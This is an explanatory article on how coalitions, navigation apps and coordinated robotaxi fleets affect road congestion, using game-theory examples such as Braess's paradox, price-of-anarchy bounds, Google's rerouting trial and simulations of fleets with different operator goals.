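| All drivers, average | 16.41 | 15.61 | 15.15 |

If everyone has a choice, the outsiders save 1.4 minutes and fleet members only about 14 seconds on average. Each member would be better off leaving the fleet while the others kept cooperating, just as the firm outside the merger earned more than either firm inside it. But if too many leave, everyone loses the benefit.

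The 100 drivers with no choice of road each lose 1.2 minutes. The operator has moved cars onto their road to relieve its own members on A, and these drivers cannot follow the others to the emptier road. They lose time even though the fleet is cooperating well and average travel time falls. Wan's theorem does not rule out this loss because it requires all drivers to have the same roads to choose from.

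The theorem also requires outsiders to choose perfectly. A fleet of 100 cars would change nothing if the other 900 drivers did so. If they choose imperfectly, the fleet does best by sending every car along A, and the other drivers then lose 14 seconds compared with before the fleet. Real fleets will mostly share the road with people who choose imperfectly, so the theorem is weak evidence that these fleets will be harmless.

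### When coordination backfires

On other networks a coalition can even hurt itself. In one example, cars from the north and cars from the south share a bridge, which takes q/100 minutes to cross when q cars use it. The 1,000 northern cars' only alternative is a 20-minute detour, while the 1,000 southern cars have their own road, which always takes 15 minutes. At the user equilibrium, all the northern cars and 500 southern cars cross the bridge, and everyone takes 15 minutes.

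Now the northern drivers form a coalition. A northern car that takes the bridge has a 15-minute trip and adds 10 minutes in total to other members' trips, so the coalition's coordinator sends it on the 20-minute detour instead. A southern driver takes its place. This continues until half of the northern cars are on the detour and all the southern ones are on the bridge, which still takes 15 minutes. The northern drivers average 17.5 minutes, and nobody has gained (own calculation). If the southern road got faster as it emptied, the southern drivers would gain.

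Catoni and Pallottino published paradoxes of this kind in 1991. Cominetti, Correa and Stier-Moses (2009) built on their work to study competing freight companies in *The Impact of Oligopolistic Competition in Networks*. They give examples in which companies that pool their shipments have higher costs as a result, and note that companies outside such a cartel may have lower costs. In another of their examples, which Wan describes, two groups travel between different places, and when one group forms a coalition, its average cost and the total cost both rise.

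In the two-route town, outsiders who take the space that the coalition frees on the faster road leave more room on the slower one, which the coalition also uses, so its members benefit too. But southern drivers who take the space freed on the bridge leave a road that is useless to the northern coalition. Cominetti and colleagues found that the paradox cannot arise on any network if all companies ship equal amounts between the same two points.

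The paradox also requires a shortsighted coordinator, one that treats the other drivers' routes as fixed. An operator that watched the bridge for a few weeks would notice that the detours did not help its members and would stop using them. Learning removes coordination that hurts the members, but an operator has no such reason to change a plan that works for its members and hurts someone else, such as the fleet's plan that delays the 100 drivers on B.

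Theorists often measure the effect of coalitions by the price of collusion. *Strategic decentralization in binary choice composite congestion games* (2015) credits the idea to Hayrapetyan and colleagues and defines it as total cost in the worst equilibrium with coalitions, divided by that in the worst equilibrium without them. A value below 1 means that coalitions help overall. It is 1.08 for the bridge, 0.95 for the fleet of 500 when everyone has a choice, and 0.92 when 100 drivers can only use B (own calculation). Outsiders lose only in the last of these cases, even though its value is the lowest and so appears to be the best.

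### Bringing the outsiders in

An obvious reply is that the group is too small. If cooperation hurts outsiders because nobody considers their interests, the remedy is to let them join until there are no outsiders left to harm.

The effect on buyers depends on who joins the group. When the third firm joins the other two, the price rises to 1/2 and the buyers' gain falls by more than half compared with three separate firms. Bringing in the buyers would help. At a price of zero, the product is worth 1/2 to them in total, so they could pay the firms the 3/16 those firms earned separately and keep 5/16, which is more than the 9/32 the buyers gained then (own calculation). But the buyers would have to act as one body and agree on who pays what.

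An agreement among everybody must also hold. In *Coalitions in Routing Games*, Blocq and Orda (2013) studied when it does, for users who each divide a substantial amount of traffic among the links of a network. They call an agreement stable if no subgroup could guarantee itself a better outcome by leaving, even if all the others then did their worst. On parallel links, the worst the others can do is what a crowd of selfish drivers would do anyway.

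Some optimal plans fail this test. If the same 403 drivers in the two-route town had to take B every day, their trips would take 18.8 minutes, but by leaving together they could guarantee themselves trips of at most 16.4. However, Blocq and Orda prove that a plan is stable if all users split their traffic in the same proportions. The town's rotation, in which each driver takes B two days out of five, is such a plan. Its trips average 14.8 minutes, while a group of 500 that left could guarantee itself nothing better than 16.2 (own calculation). This kind of stability assumes that the leavers expect the worst, so a single driver still has a reason to opt out.

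Blocq and Orda also consider networks in which a user's performance depends only on its most congested link, and apply a fairness rule to choose among the stable agreements. Under this rule, either all traffic follows the optimum, or only the smallest user does worse than it would at the optimum. If the two smallest users are the same size, all traffic follows the optimum.

The 100 drivers who can reach only B have even less bargaining power than a small user, because they cannot threaten to go elsewhere. Under a contract like those Tewolde and colleagues tested, the result would depend on which rights each side has at the start. The fleet's members gain about 390 minutes a day and the 100 drivers lose about 116 (own calculation). If these drivers have a right to their old travel time, the operator can compensate them in full for the fleet's use of their road and its members still come out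 ahead. Without that right, the drivers would have to pay the operator to keep the fleet off their road. Even the full value of the time they would save would not be enough, so the fleet would still use the road and they would get no compensation.

Someone would also have to represent the drivers on B. An operator could include their travel time in its cars' goal, but it would decide how much that time counts and could change its mind. People could each have software that bargains for them, though the better software would probably go to those who can afford it, and Hammond and colleagues list inequality between people's agents among the ethical problems of such systems. An elected council would answer to all 1,000 drivers, but 900 of them belong to groups that gain on average, so a majority might well approve the fleet. A veto for the drivers on B would protect them completely, but it would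 also let any one of them block a change that saves the other 900 a total of about 1,370 minutes every morning.

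## Good route advice to each driver, slower traffic for all

Drivers can also slow one another down without cooperating, when each driver's software serves only that driver. For example, an app might always show drivers in the two-route town which road is faster. The table gives travel times in minutes as more of the thousand drivers follow the app, while the rest choose as imperfectly as before (own calculation).

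| Drivers following the app | Their own trips | Other drivers, average | All drivers, average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 15.16 | 15.16 |
| 100 | 14.32 | 15.39 | 15.29 |
| 250 | 14.91 | 15.76 | 15.55 |
| 510 or more | 16.41 | 16.41 | 16.41 |

Until about 510 drivers use the app, a driver with it is faster than the average driver without it, so drivers have a reason to install it. But each new user adds to the traffic on road A. Once about 300 drivers follow the app, their trips take longer than the average trip did before anyone had it. At 510 users, the two roads take equally long and the app no longer gives an advantage. The average trip then takes 75 seconds longer than it did before anyone had the app, even though the app correctly showed each user the faster road.

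The 75-second figure is right only if every driver who took the slower road had misjudged the travel times, and some will have preferred that road. If preferences explained all of the spread, the drivers would already know the travel times, so an app that displayed them would change nothing and the mean would stay at 15.16 minutes. If these drivers obeyed the app anyway, they would have longer trips and also lose the ability to follow their own taste. On the usual reading of the logit rule, that ability was worth another 3.2 minutes per trip on average (own calculation).

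### Braess's paradox

In the two-route town, drivers who used to take B gain a little when everyone gets the app. On some other networks, every driver loses. The mathematician Dietrich Braess described such a network in 1968. *Overcoming the Price of Anarchy by Steering with Recommendations* (Carissimo, Korecki and Dailisan, 2025) uses a standard version of it, converted here into minutes.

A thousand drivers cross a valley by a northern or a southern route. Each route has a narrow stretch, which takes q/50 minutes when q cars use it, and a wide stretch, which always takes 20 minutes. The northern route starts with its narrow stretch, and the southern route ends with its own. The drivers split evenly, so each spends 10 minutes on the narrow stretch and 20 on the wide one, for a total of 30 minutes.

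The town then opens a short link between the midpoints of the two routes, which takes almost no time to cross. A driver can now start on the northern narrow stretch, cross over and finish on the southern one. The first driver to do this needs only 20 minutes. Others follow, and the narrow stretches fill up. Even with all thousand cars, a narrow stretch takes no more than 20 minutes, so it is never slower than the wide one, and everyone ends up driving both narrow stretches. The trip now takes 40 minutes. Nobody can shorten it alone, because a driver who goes back to a wide stretch still spends 20 minutes there and 20 on a narrow one.

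All thousand drivers lose 10 minutes, so there are no winners to compensate the losers, and closing the link would help everyone. *How Much Can Approximate Equilibria Change the Social Cost of Selfish Routing?* (Cheng and Jiang, 2026) cites a theorem by Milchtaich on which networks can produce this paradox. A network of two-way roads between two points cannot produce it if the network can be built entirely by joining roads side by side or end to end. Any other network can produce it for some travel times. Two parallel roads therefore cannot produce the paradox, but they can still produce the slowdown in the table.

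### Limits on the damage

The best plan for the valley leaves the link empty, so the price of anarchy, the ratio of travel time at equilibrium to travel time at the optimum, is 40/30. Tim Roughgarden and Éva Tardos proved that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 on a network of any size if each road's travel time is a linear function of its traffic, t(q) = aq + b. The bound has a short proof. Let f be the traffic on a road at the equilibrium and g its traffic at the optimum.

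1. At the equilibrium every driver already has a fastest route. If travel times were frozen at their equilibrium values, rearranging the drivers as in the optimum would save nothing. The equilibrium total is therefore at most the sum of g·t(f) over all roads.
2. On each road, g·t(f) exceeds the actual total at the optimum, g·t(g), by a·g·(f − g). This product is largest when g is half of f, so it is at most a·f²/4. That is no more than a quarter of f·t(f), the road's total at the equilibrium.
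3. Adding up the roads, the equilibrium total is at most the optimum total plus a quarter of the equilibrium total. Three quarters of the equilibrium total is then no more than the optimum total, which gives 4/3.

On real roads, travel time rises faster than linearly with traffic. *Controlling Traffic without Tolls* (Kosay, Saltan and colleagues, 2025) gives a bound of 2.151 for the formula that traffic engineers commonly use, in which delay grows with the fourth power of traffic. The bound rises without limit as delay grows more steeply with traffic.

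The bound also limits the harm that apps can do. Total travel time before the apps was at least the optimal total, however people drove. If the number of trips stays the same, apps that bring about the user equilibrium can therefore raise total travel time by at most a third on linear roads. The increase reaches this limit in the valley. In the two-route town it is 8%, far below the limit for that town.

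### Learning about more roads

An app can produce Braess's paradox without a new road being built, by showing drivers a link that most of them did not know about. Suppose the link in the valley has always existed and 500 drivers know about it. Their trips take 30 minutes and everyone else's take 35, so any one of the other drivers would save 5 minutes by finding out about it. If an app tells all of them, the narrow stretches fill up and everyone's trip takes 40 minutes, which is 5 minutes longer than the newly informed drivers took before (own calculation).

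Acemoglu, Makhdoumi, Malekian and Ozdaglar used the name "informational Braess paradox" for cases where a group of drivers learns of more routes and ends up with longer trips. They proved that it can arise on more kinds of network than the original paradox, including some where building a new road could never slow everyone down.

Advice can also fail because everyone reacts to it in the same way. *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026) studied AI agents that repeatedly and separately chose between two roads. While they received an advisory containing a warning, most stayed on one road and left the other almost empty. When plain numerical reports replaced the advisory, 96 to 100% of the agents moved to the empty road at once, and the average trip in that round took 94 to 100 minutes. The swings then shrank, and trips in later rounds averaged 67 to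 74 minutes.

Another problem is that an app learns about a road from the people driving on it. Li and Duan (2025), in *To Analyze and Regulate Human-in-the-loop Learning for Congestion Games*, model one safe road and several risky ones whose condition changes at random. Drivers arrive one at a time and take whichever road currently looks fastest. After reports of a hazard on a risky road, later drivers avoid it, and nobody finds out when it has cleared. Li and Duan prove that the price of anarchy, the ratio of total travel time under these choices to the lowest achievable total, can be arbitrarily large if future drivers count nearly as much as present ones. Their remedy is for the app to withhold its latest report when drivers would otherwise avoid a road worth checking, which keeps the ratio below 2. The ratio can grow without limit only if every driver follows the app and the app has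 no other source of information. A roadside sensor, or a few drivers who ignore the app, would supply the missing information.

### What apps save

Advice helps most when something unexpected happens. Suppose a crash on road A in the two-route town halves its capacity. Drivers who don't know about the crash and choose as usual average 33.2 minutes. If all of them have apps, enough switch to B to bring every trip down to 21.9 minutes. The apps save each driver about 11 minutes on such a morning and add 75 seconds on an ordinary one, so they shorten the average trip if crashes like this happen on more than about one morning in ten (own calculation). With local radio the threshold would be higher, because some drivers would learn of the crash anyway.

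Google's own study, *Quantifying the sustainability impact of Google Maps* (Cabannes, Subramaniam and colleagues, 2021), simulated Salt Lake City and found that the app's users saved 6.5% of their travel time on average. Those for whom it found a different route saved 12.5%. The simulation used traffic from the Covid-19 pandemic, when roads were emptier than usual and a driver who changed route delayed few others. The figures also cover only the app's users. In the two-route town, the first hundred users save time too, even though the average driver loses time.

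*The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Pedreschi and colleagues, 2024) simulates how the effect of these services on everyone changes as more drivers use them. The simulations use real routes requested from Google Maps, Bing Maps, Mapbox and TomTom for the morning peak in Florence, Milan and Rome. The share of drivers who follow a service rises from 0 to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. The other drivers take roughly the fastest route, with random deviations to imitate human judgement. The paper reports CO₂ emissions, which reflect distance, speed and stop-and-go driving.

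In light traffic, most services lowered emissions, and the reduction grew as more drivers followed them. In heavy traffic, the result depended on the city. In Milan, emissions were 19 to 22% lower when every driver followed Google Maps or TomTom than when none did. In Rome, the share of drivers at which emissions were lowest ranged from 20 to 70%, depending on the service. Beyond certain levels of adoption, four services led to higher emissions than using no service, by up to 9.1% for Bing Maps. Cornacchia and colleagues suggest that the services in Milan favoured main roads that had room, while those in Rome sent more cars to roads that were already busy. TomTom's eco-routing, which takes fuel into account on each trip, followed the same pattern as the other services.

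The simulated services relied on typical traffic for the time of day, so they did not react to the jams they caused. Real services do, which probably makes the damage at full adoption smaller. But *Impact of navigation apps on congestion and spread dynamics* (2024), by Bagabaldo and colleagues, found a similar limit for apps that react. Traffic moved best when 30 to 60% of drivers used dynamic routing. Congestion, modeled as an infection that passes from road to road, spread least relative to how fast it cleared when 40% of drivers did.

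Both studies find that the first users help traffic as a whole, but in the two-route town even the first users slow it down. This is because the app removes drivers' mistakes, which happen to help traffic in the town but in a real city will often send people into jams.

Planetizen (2018) reported a study from the Institute of Transportation Studies at the University of California, Berkeley, then directed by Alexandre Bayen, in which apps could help the individual driver in some scenarios and still make congestion worse overall. *The impact of information-aware routing on road traffic* (Cabannes, 2022), a thesis supervised by Bayen, describes how apps spread congestion through the network. This does not necessarily increase total congestion, but it does bring traffic to people who had little of it before.

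### Google's trial in ten cities

Google then tested on real roads whether advice that favored each driver slightly less would help. *The power of collaboration* (Arora and Kreidieh, 2026) describes a six-month trial in ten US cities. In each city, the researchers picked about 100 regularly congested road segments. On some days, Google Maps treated routes through these segments as slower than they were and sent drivers along alternatives with similar travel times. On other days, it worked as usual. The researchers switched the routing for whole cities rather than for individual drivers because less congestion benefits everyone on the road, including people who do not use the app.

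Google Maps' rerouting affected fewer than 2% of trips. Speeds on the targeted segments rose by a median of about 2%. On all affected segments, including those that received the diverted traffic, speeds rose by about 0.35%. The diverted drivers' routes took about 30 seconds longer than the fastest ones, according to *Google Maps 刻意令 2% 司機繞路 實測證實少量分流可緩解擁堵* (2026), a report by the Hong Kong technology site unwire.hk.

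The two-route town shows how a few detours can shorten the average trip. Suppose everyone there has an app, and the apps send drivers to B until it takes 30 seconds longer than A. Only 12 of the 1,000 drivers have to switch to B. Drivers on A save 22 seconds, those on B lose 8, and the average trip becomes 14 seconds shorter (own calculation).

In the real cities the average driver gained less. RedState's *Google Maps Sent Drivers the Long Way on Purpose, Without Their Consent* (2026), a hostile piece on a conservative opinion site, cites two figures from Google's paper, a 0.69% fall in trip times and an average saving of 0.25% of a trip. On a half-hour drive these come to about 12 and 5 seconds. RedState also objects that Google did not tell the drivers and keeps the traffic data confidential, so outsiders cannot check the results, although *Nature Cities* had the paper peer-reviewed. The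 objection about consent does not depend on the size of the effect, since a driver who would have agreed to a 30-second detour to help others might still mind not being asked.

The trial is good evidence that ordinary advice leaves some avoidable congestion, as the theory predicts. But its control days used normal Google Maps routing, so it can't show whether traffic would be better or worse without apps.

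### Complaints from residential streets

The loudest complaints about apps come from people who live beside shortcuts. In Fremont, California, Google Maps offered commuters a 28-minute drive through the town instead of 32 minutes on the freeway, according to ABC7 News' *Bay Area transportation experts say apps may make traffic worse*. The city banned some turns and added stop signs, but the apps then led drivers through the next neighbourhood. Finally, the city lengthened red lights on parts of Mission Boulevard so that the shortcut would no longer save time. According to KALW (2017), Waze accounted for a new sign soon after the city reported it, but Google Maps took more than three months, although Google owns both.

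These reports show that the apps offered the shortcuts and that the city acted against them. They do not measure how many cars came because of an app, or whether accidents increased. Commuting may have grown at the same time, so measuring the apps' effect would require comparing streets they recommended with similar streets they did not, before and after the recommendations began.

Simulations also leave it unclear whether navigation apps move traffic onto local streets. In simulations by Cornacchia and colleagues, traffic moved toward highways and major arterial roads, whose share of emissions in Florence rose from 18% when no one used a navigation service to 36% when everyone did. The same paper cites earlier studies in which apps moved traffic from highways to local streets, and others in which some routing strategies reduced the risk of accidents. Citywide figures can also hide what residents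 complain about, because a hundred extra cars an hour can disrupt a quiet street but barely affect a highway.

California may soon collect better evidence. A bill, AB 2015, would require the state's transport agency to study how navigation apps affect highways and local roads, including their safety, and to report by January 2028. By mid-September 2026 the bill had passed the legislature and was awaiting the governor's decision, according to unwire.hk.

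### Charging drivers for the delay they cause

*A survey on the impacts of recommender systems* (2024) describes a simulation in which socially optimal routing cut the time lost in congestion by up to 30%, or between one and three minutes per trip. The textbook way to achieve this routing is to charge each driver a toll equal to the delay they cause others, q·t′(q), converted into money.

The two-route town can reach the optimum by charging drivers on A for the difference in travel time between the two roads. At the optimum this is 6.7 minutes, or €1.67 if everybody values an hour at €15. Drivers on A then spend 12.1 minutes and pay a toll worth another 6.7, while those on B spend 18.8 minutes and pay nothing. Everyone is worse off than without the toll, when the trip took 16.4 minutes, until the town returns the money. The toll raises about €995 each morning, and refunding €1 to every driver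 leaves each of them better off than without the toll by the equivalent of 1.6 minutes (own calculation).

Drivers value their time differently. A driver who values an hour at €5 would have to save 20 minutes for the toll to be worth paying, so she always takes the slow road. The refund would more than compensate her, but if the town spends the money on something else, she loses time without compensation. Carissimo and colleagues also point out that road pricing in practice has worked mainly by reducing trips, and that its success depends heavily on public transport. Its record is therefore weak evidence that tolls improve people's choice of route.

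Kosay and colleagues propose making drivers wait instead of charging them tolls. Self-driving cars would request permission to cross each junction, and the system would treat some requests as if they had arrived earlier or later, depending on the car's route. In simulations on a standard test network, this closed up to 71% of the gap between the user equilibrium and the optimum. Fremont's long red lights are a cruder version of the same idea, because they delay everyone at the junction, including residents. Unlike tolls, delays raise no money that could be returned to drivers.

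### Advice that drivers will follow

Apps could also steer people toward the optimum by recommendation alone, as Google's trial did on a small scale. In theory this should fail, because a driver who knows that the other road is faster will take it whatever her phone suggests. Carissimo and colleagues explain that in a game with very many drivers, any recommendations that nobody has a reason to disobey lead back to the user equilibrium.

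Their own experiment avoids this result by using simulated drivers that are not fully rational. Each driver keeps a score for every route under every signal it might receive, and updates the scores after each trip. The recommender can read these scores and picks the signals that will trigger the desired choices. This method reliably steered even large populations to the optimum on a Braess network. No app could read such scores in human drivers, and choosing signals for the behaviour they trigger would be manipulation even if everyone arrived sooner.

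A gentler approach relies on drivers accepting a slightly slower route. Cheng and Jiang give an example with ten pairs of roads in a row, where each driver takes the uncongested but slower road at just one of the ten. Every trip is then about 1% longer than the fastest one available and 9% shorter than at the user equilibrium. On networks built only by joining roads side by side or end to end, the saving shrinks in proportion to the extra time drivers will tolerate. On general networks, the same tolerance can raise total travel time by as much as it can lower it, so an app that relies on it needs a good model of the city.

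Competition between apps limits the savings further. *Fragmented Obedient Equilibria in Routing Games* (Wang and Anastasopoulos, 2026) studies several apps that each minimise the total travel time of their own users. Users follow a recommendation unless they expect to save more than a certain amount by ignoring it. In a fragmented obedient equilibrium, all users are willing to follow the advice they get, and no app can reduce its own users' total travel time by changing its advice.

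Their example is a Braess network like the valley, except that the wide stretches take 15 minutes. In these units, trips take 30 minutes when drivers are selfish and 25 at the optimum (own calculation). If users tolerate a loss of one minute, trips take about 28.6 minutes however many apps there are, even if one app serves everyone. With a tolerance of five minutes, two apps of equal size come close to the optimum, while four bring trips down only to 26.4 minutes and eight to 27.8. Tolerating larger losses does not shorten trips further, because each app routes its users without counting the delay they cause everyone else, who with eight apps are seven eighths of the drivers.

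Wang and Anastasopoulos note that this one network does not establish a general rule about the number of apps. They also assume that users never switch apps. At the optimum in their example, any driver could save five minutes by taking the link, so an app that kept its users off the link could lose them to a rival that did not.

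## Vehicle fleets that coordinate their routes

Robotaxis go where their operator sends them, whereas drivers can ignore a navigation app that suggests a slower road, or switch to another app. An operator can therefore keep part of its fleet on a slower road indefinitely and pursue goals that no driver would accept from an app. Jamróz and colleagues simulated five such goals in the two-route town.

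### A fleet arrives on day 200

The simulation starts with a thousand human drivers who know only how long each of the two roads takes when empty. Each driver keeps an estimate of the travel time on each road. After a trip, her new estimate for the road she used is 80% the old estimate and 20% the time the trip took. A driver who expected 14 minutes on A and needed 19 will therefore expect 15 the next day. Her estimate for the other road doesn't change, because nobody tells her how long it took.

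Each driver also has a lasting taste for each road, which the program draws once at random and expresses in minutes. On nine days out of ten, she takes the road with the lower sum of expected time and taste. On the tenth, she picks at random, so she may discover that a road she has been avoiding has improved.

After 100 days the traffic has settled, and the researchers record travel times for another 100 days. On day 200 they assign a fixed share of the cars to a fleet. They let traffic settle again and measure travel times from day 301 to day 400. The remaining human drivers keep learning throughout. The fleet's cars drive like all the others, so any effect comes from route choice alone.

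Every morning the operator knows exactly how many humans will take each road. It then splits its own cars between A and B so as to make this sum as small as possible for that day:

a × (total travel time of the fleet) + b × (total travel time of the human drivers)

The two weights define the five goals.

| Goal | a | b | What the operator wants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish | 1 | 0 | Short trips for the fleet |
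| Altruistic | 0 | 1 | Short trips for human drivers |
| Social | 1 | 1 | The lowest total for everyone |
| Malicious | 0 | −1 | Long trips for human drivers |
| Disruptive | 1 | −9 | Long trips for human drivers, at a limited cost to the fleet |

A company would pursue the selfish goal by default, and a city would want the social one. Jamróz and colleagues suggest that an altruistic fleet might carry goods that don't spoil, and that a malicious one might want to push other vehicles out of a district to control it later. They describe the disruptive goal as a more realistic form of malice, for an operator that limits the delay to its own cars. With these weights, the operator would still accept up to nine minutes of delay to its own cars for every minute it delays human drivers.

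### Who gains from a selfish fleet

Jamróz and colleagues compare travel times through three main ratios:

- fleet advantage: human drivers' mean time after the change, divided by the fleet's
- effect of joining the fleet: human drivers' mean time before the change, divided by the fleet's mean time after it
- effect of remaining a human driver: human drivers' mean time before the change, divided by their mean time after it

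A value above 1 is good news for whoever the ratio describes. Only the last ratio measures harm to the people outside the fleet. An operator could truthfully advertise that its customers arrive sooner than other drivers, and nobody could tell from this whether the others had lost time. (A fourth ratio repeats the last one with each driver's tastes added to the clock time, and mostly gives similar results.)

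The table shows how a selfish fleet changes mean travel times (in minutes) in the two-route town. It uses the logit rule with a spread of 5 minutes instead of the full simulation (own calculation).

| Cars in the fleet | Share of the fleet on A | Fleet | Other drivers | Everyone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 15.16 | 15.16 |
| 100 | 100% | 14.32 | 15.39 | 15.29 |
| 200 | 75% | 14.99 | 15.28 | 15.22 |
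| 275 | 67% | 15.16 | 15.16 | 15.16 |
| 400 | 61% | 15.25 | 14.95 | 15.07 |
| 500 | 59% | 15.25 | 14.75 | 15.00 |
| 700 | 58% | 15.14 | 14.31 | 14.89 |
| 1,000 | 60% | 14.82 | – | 14.82 |

With 100 cars, the three ratios are 1.07, 1.06 and 0.985, so the fleet gains and the other drivers lose. With 500 cars, they are 0.97, 0.99 and 1.03, so the other drivers gain and the fleet does slightly worse than the drivers it replaced (own calculation).

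The small fleet gains because human drivers use the faster road less than they would if they cared only about travel time. Before the fleet came, A was about 3.6 minutes faster than B. Sending all 100 fleet cars to A adds only 12 cars there overall, because most of them were already using it and some human drivers move to B in response. The extra 12 cars still slow down everyone on A.

A fleet of 500 can't use A in the same way, because its cars would mostly delay each other. One more fleet car on A would take 13.5 minutes and add a combined 7.7 minutes to the trips of the fleet's other cars. On B it would take 17.9 minutes and add 3.3. The total is 21.2 minutes on either road, so the operator has no reason to change the split. It now sends 297 cars on A, compared with 335 of the 500 drivers it replaced. A gets faster, and the human drivers, most of whom use it, save 25 seconds on average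 (own calculation).

Like the small coalitions described earlier, a small fleet could neither gain nor do harm if human drivers always equalised travel times on the two roads. Wherever the operator sent its 100 cars, the other drivers would switch roads until every trip again took 16.4 minutes.

### The tipping point

In the simulation by Jamróz and colleagues, selfish fleets begin to help human drivers when they make up around 25% of traffic. In the table, the change comes at about 275 cars. A fleet of that size splits its cars between the roads in the same proportion as the drivers it replaced, so nothing changes for anyone. A smaller fleet puts more cars on road A than those drivers did, and a larger one puts fewer.

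The paper's results section says that the members of a large selfish fleet have longer travel times than people had before, but its discussion says that they have shorter ones. On the logit calculation, both can be right, depending on the fleet's size. Fleets of about 275 to 670 cars have longer trips than before, by at most six seconds, and larger fleets have shorter trips (own calculation).

Oddly, the selfish operator ends up worse off than if it had copied the drivers it replaced. This happens because, like the shortsighted coordinator in the bridge example, it plans one day at a time and does not foresee that more humans will use A once it moves some of its cars to B.

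An operator that planned more than a day ahead would take this reaction into account, and the human drivers would lose much of what they gain from large fleets. With 300 cars, it would send about 255 along A and bring its own average down to 15.0 minutes. The other drivers would then average about 15.6 minutes, 25 seconds more than before the fleet came. With a fleet that plans one day at a time, they save two seconds. With 500 cars, the operator that plans further ahead would send about 340 along A, and the other drivers would average 15.2 minutes instead of 14.75 (own calculation). The tipping point at 25% is a poor guide to policy because it depends on an operator that can predict tomorrow's traffic perfectly but ignores the days after that.

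### How much human error and traffic matter

The tipping point also rises with the spread in human choices. If the spread is 1 minute, so that most people find the faster road, a fleet stops hurting other drivers at about 55 cars. If the spread is 10 minutes, the fleet needs about 560 cars (own calculation). In the simulations, too, selfish fleets gain most when they are small and people choose erratically, while human drivers benefit most when they choose well and the fleet is large.

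These results suggest that a good navigation app in every car would protect human drivers from small fleets. But the average trip would take longer, because everyone needs 16.4 minutes at the user equilibrium, which is more than any average in the table.

Light traffic makes human drivers more vulnerable. If only 250 people cross the town in the morning, A is so much faster that even a large fleet can send all its cars there. When half the cars belong to a selfish fleet, its trips shorten from 7.2 to 6.1 minutes, while the other drivers' trips lengthen from 7.2 to 7.4 minutes (own calculation). The mean for the whole town falls because the operator has corrected real mistakes, but only the fleet benefits. Jamróz and colleagues find that, in light traffic, human drivers lose more as the fleet's share grows.

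In a town with 2,600 drivers, both roads take 46 or 47 minutes, and A is only about a minute faster (own calculation), so being in the fleet hardly affects travel time. For traffic between these extremes, the fleet is faster than the human drivers according to the paper's text, but slower according to the caption of the corresponding figure. In the calculation for 1,000 drivers, a large fleet is slower, as in the caption, and a small fleet is faster, as in the text.

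### What the other four goals do

A small social fleet sends all its cars along B because too many people use A. Once the fleet has about 246 cars, the town reaches the system optimum. The fleet's passengers then need 18.8 minutes, while the human drivers average 13.5 (own calculation), so nobody would join such a fleet to save time. An altruistic fleet puts virtually all its cars on whichever road is slower. If 500 cars all took B, for example, they would need 21.8 minutes and the other drivers 10.2. The town's average would be about 16.0 minutes, longer than without a fleet (own calculation).

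Small malicious or disruptive fleets behave much like small selfish ones. Most human drivers are on A, the faster road, so sending cars there is the best way both to delay those drivers and to arrive soon. A city that saw a small fleet crowd A couldn't tell from the traffic whether the operator was trying to serve its customers or hurt everyone else.

Large malicious fleets make traffic swing back and forth between two roads, which lengthens everyone's trips, including the fleet's own. Human drivers learn slowly and only from their own trips, so the fleet's operator can fill the road that most of them are about to take and follow them when they move to the other one.

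Jamróz and colleagues measure the effect on the town in two ways. The optimality gap is the mean travel time minus the mean at the system optimum. The equity gap is the standard deviation of all drivers' travel times on a given day, or how far a typical trip lies from the mean. The table gives both in minutes (own calculation).

| State | Optimality gap | Equity gap |
|---|---|---|
| User equilibrium | 1.59 | 0 |
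| Imperfect human choice, no fleet | 0.34 | 1.67 |
| Selfish fleet of 100 | 0.47 | 1.41 |
| Selfish fleet of 500 | 0.18 | 2.10 |
| Social fleet of 246 | 0 | 3.28 |

In these five states, the equity gap rises whenever the optimality gap falls. At the optimum, some people must use a road that takes 6.7 minutes longer, whereas at the user equilibrium all trips are equally slow. But the equity gap is a weak measure of fairness. It is the same whether the human drivers or the fleet's passengers are on the slow road, and whether people take turns on it or one group uses it every day. The selfish fleet of 100 would also count as an improvement by this measure, although it makes the people outside it worse off.

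### Drivers who can join the fleet

Drivers who lose time because of the fleet could avoid the loss by joining it. In a further experiment, Jamróz and colleagues let everyone join or leave the fleet after day 200. People consider switching only if they expect to save more than a minute, and their daily chance of switching rises with the expected saving, reaching one half at ten minutes. Some versions also discount time spent in a fleet car by up to 70%, because passengers don't have to drive.

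Without a discount, a selfish fleet typically settles at around 20% of all cars. At that size, its passengers are better off than before and human drivers are worse off. Letting people choose between riding with the fleet and driving themselves therefore does not remove the harm, and may keep the fleet at a size where the harm occurs. Deeper discounts lead to much larger fleets, and the remaining human drivers then usually benefit.

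Malicious and disruptive fleets ended up with the largest market shares in most versions. An operator paid per passenger could therefore have a commercial reason to make driving one's own car unpleasant. The result depends on a switching formula that Jamróz and colleagues call simplified. Real drivers could also complain to the city, take the train or refuse to buy from a company they blamed for the jams. Even so, the result is a reason not to treat a growing customer base as evidence that a fleet is good for the town.

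### Tests on street maps

Jamróz and colleagues argue that real cities should be easier to exploit than the two-road network in their model, because cities have more routes, traffic fluctuates more, and people are less consistent than simulated drivers. They concede that no real operator would know the travel-time formulas, and that human drivers may have better information than in the model. Tests in which vehicles must learn their routes on real street maps mostly support these concessions.

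*Impact of Collective Behaviors of Autonomous Vehicles on Urban Traffic Dynamics* (Akman, Psarou and colleagues, 2025) simulates 1,200 drivers on a map of Csömör, a small town in Hungary. The drivers travel from two starting points to two destinations, with three routes for each combination. After 1,000 days, autonomous vehicles that learn replace about a third of the drivers. The vehicles train for 3,000 days while the remaining humans' habits stay fixed, and then vehicles and humans both learn for another 2,000 days. The researchers ran the simulation three times for each of six vehicle goals.

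The vehicles shortened their trips by up to 5%. They ended up faster than the human drivers under every goal that gave weight to a vehicle's own travel time. The effect on the human drivers varied with the goal. Routes in this town take between 40 seconds and just over three minutes on empty roads, so a 5% saving is probably a matter of seconds.

These vehicles are not a fleet in the strict sense, because no operator coordinates them. Each one learns separately from its own reward, even when that reward includes the travel times of others. The same is true of the vehicles in the Ingolstadt experiments below. When each vehicle is selfish, the situation is more like a town where many drivers use good navigation apps than one with a single powerful operator.

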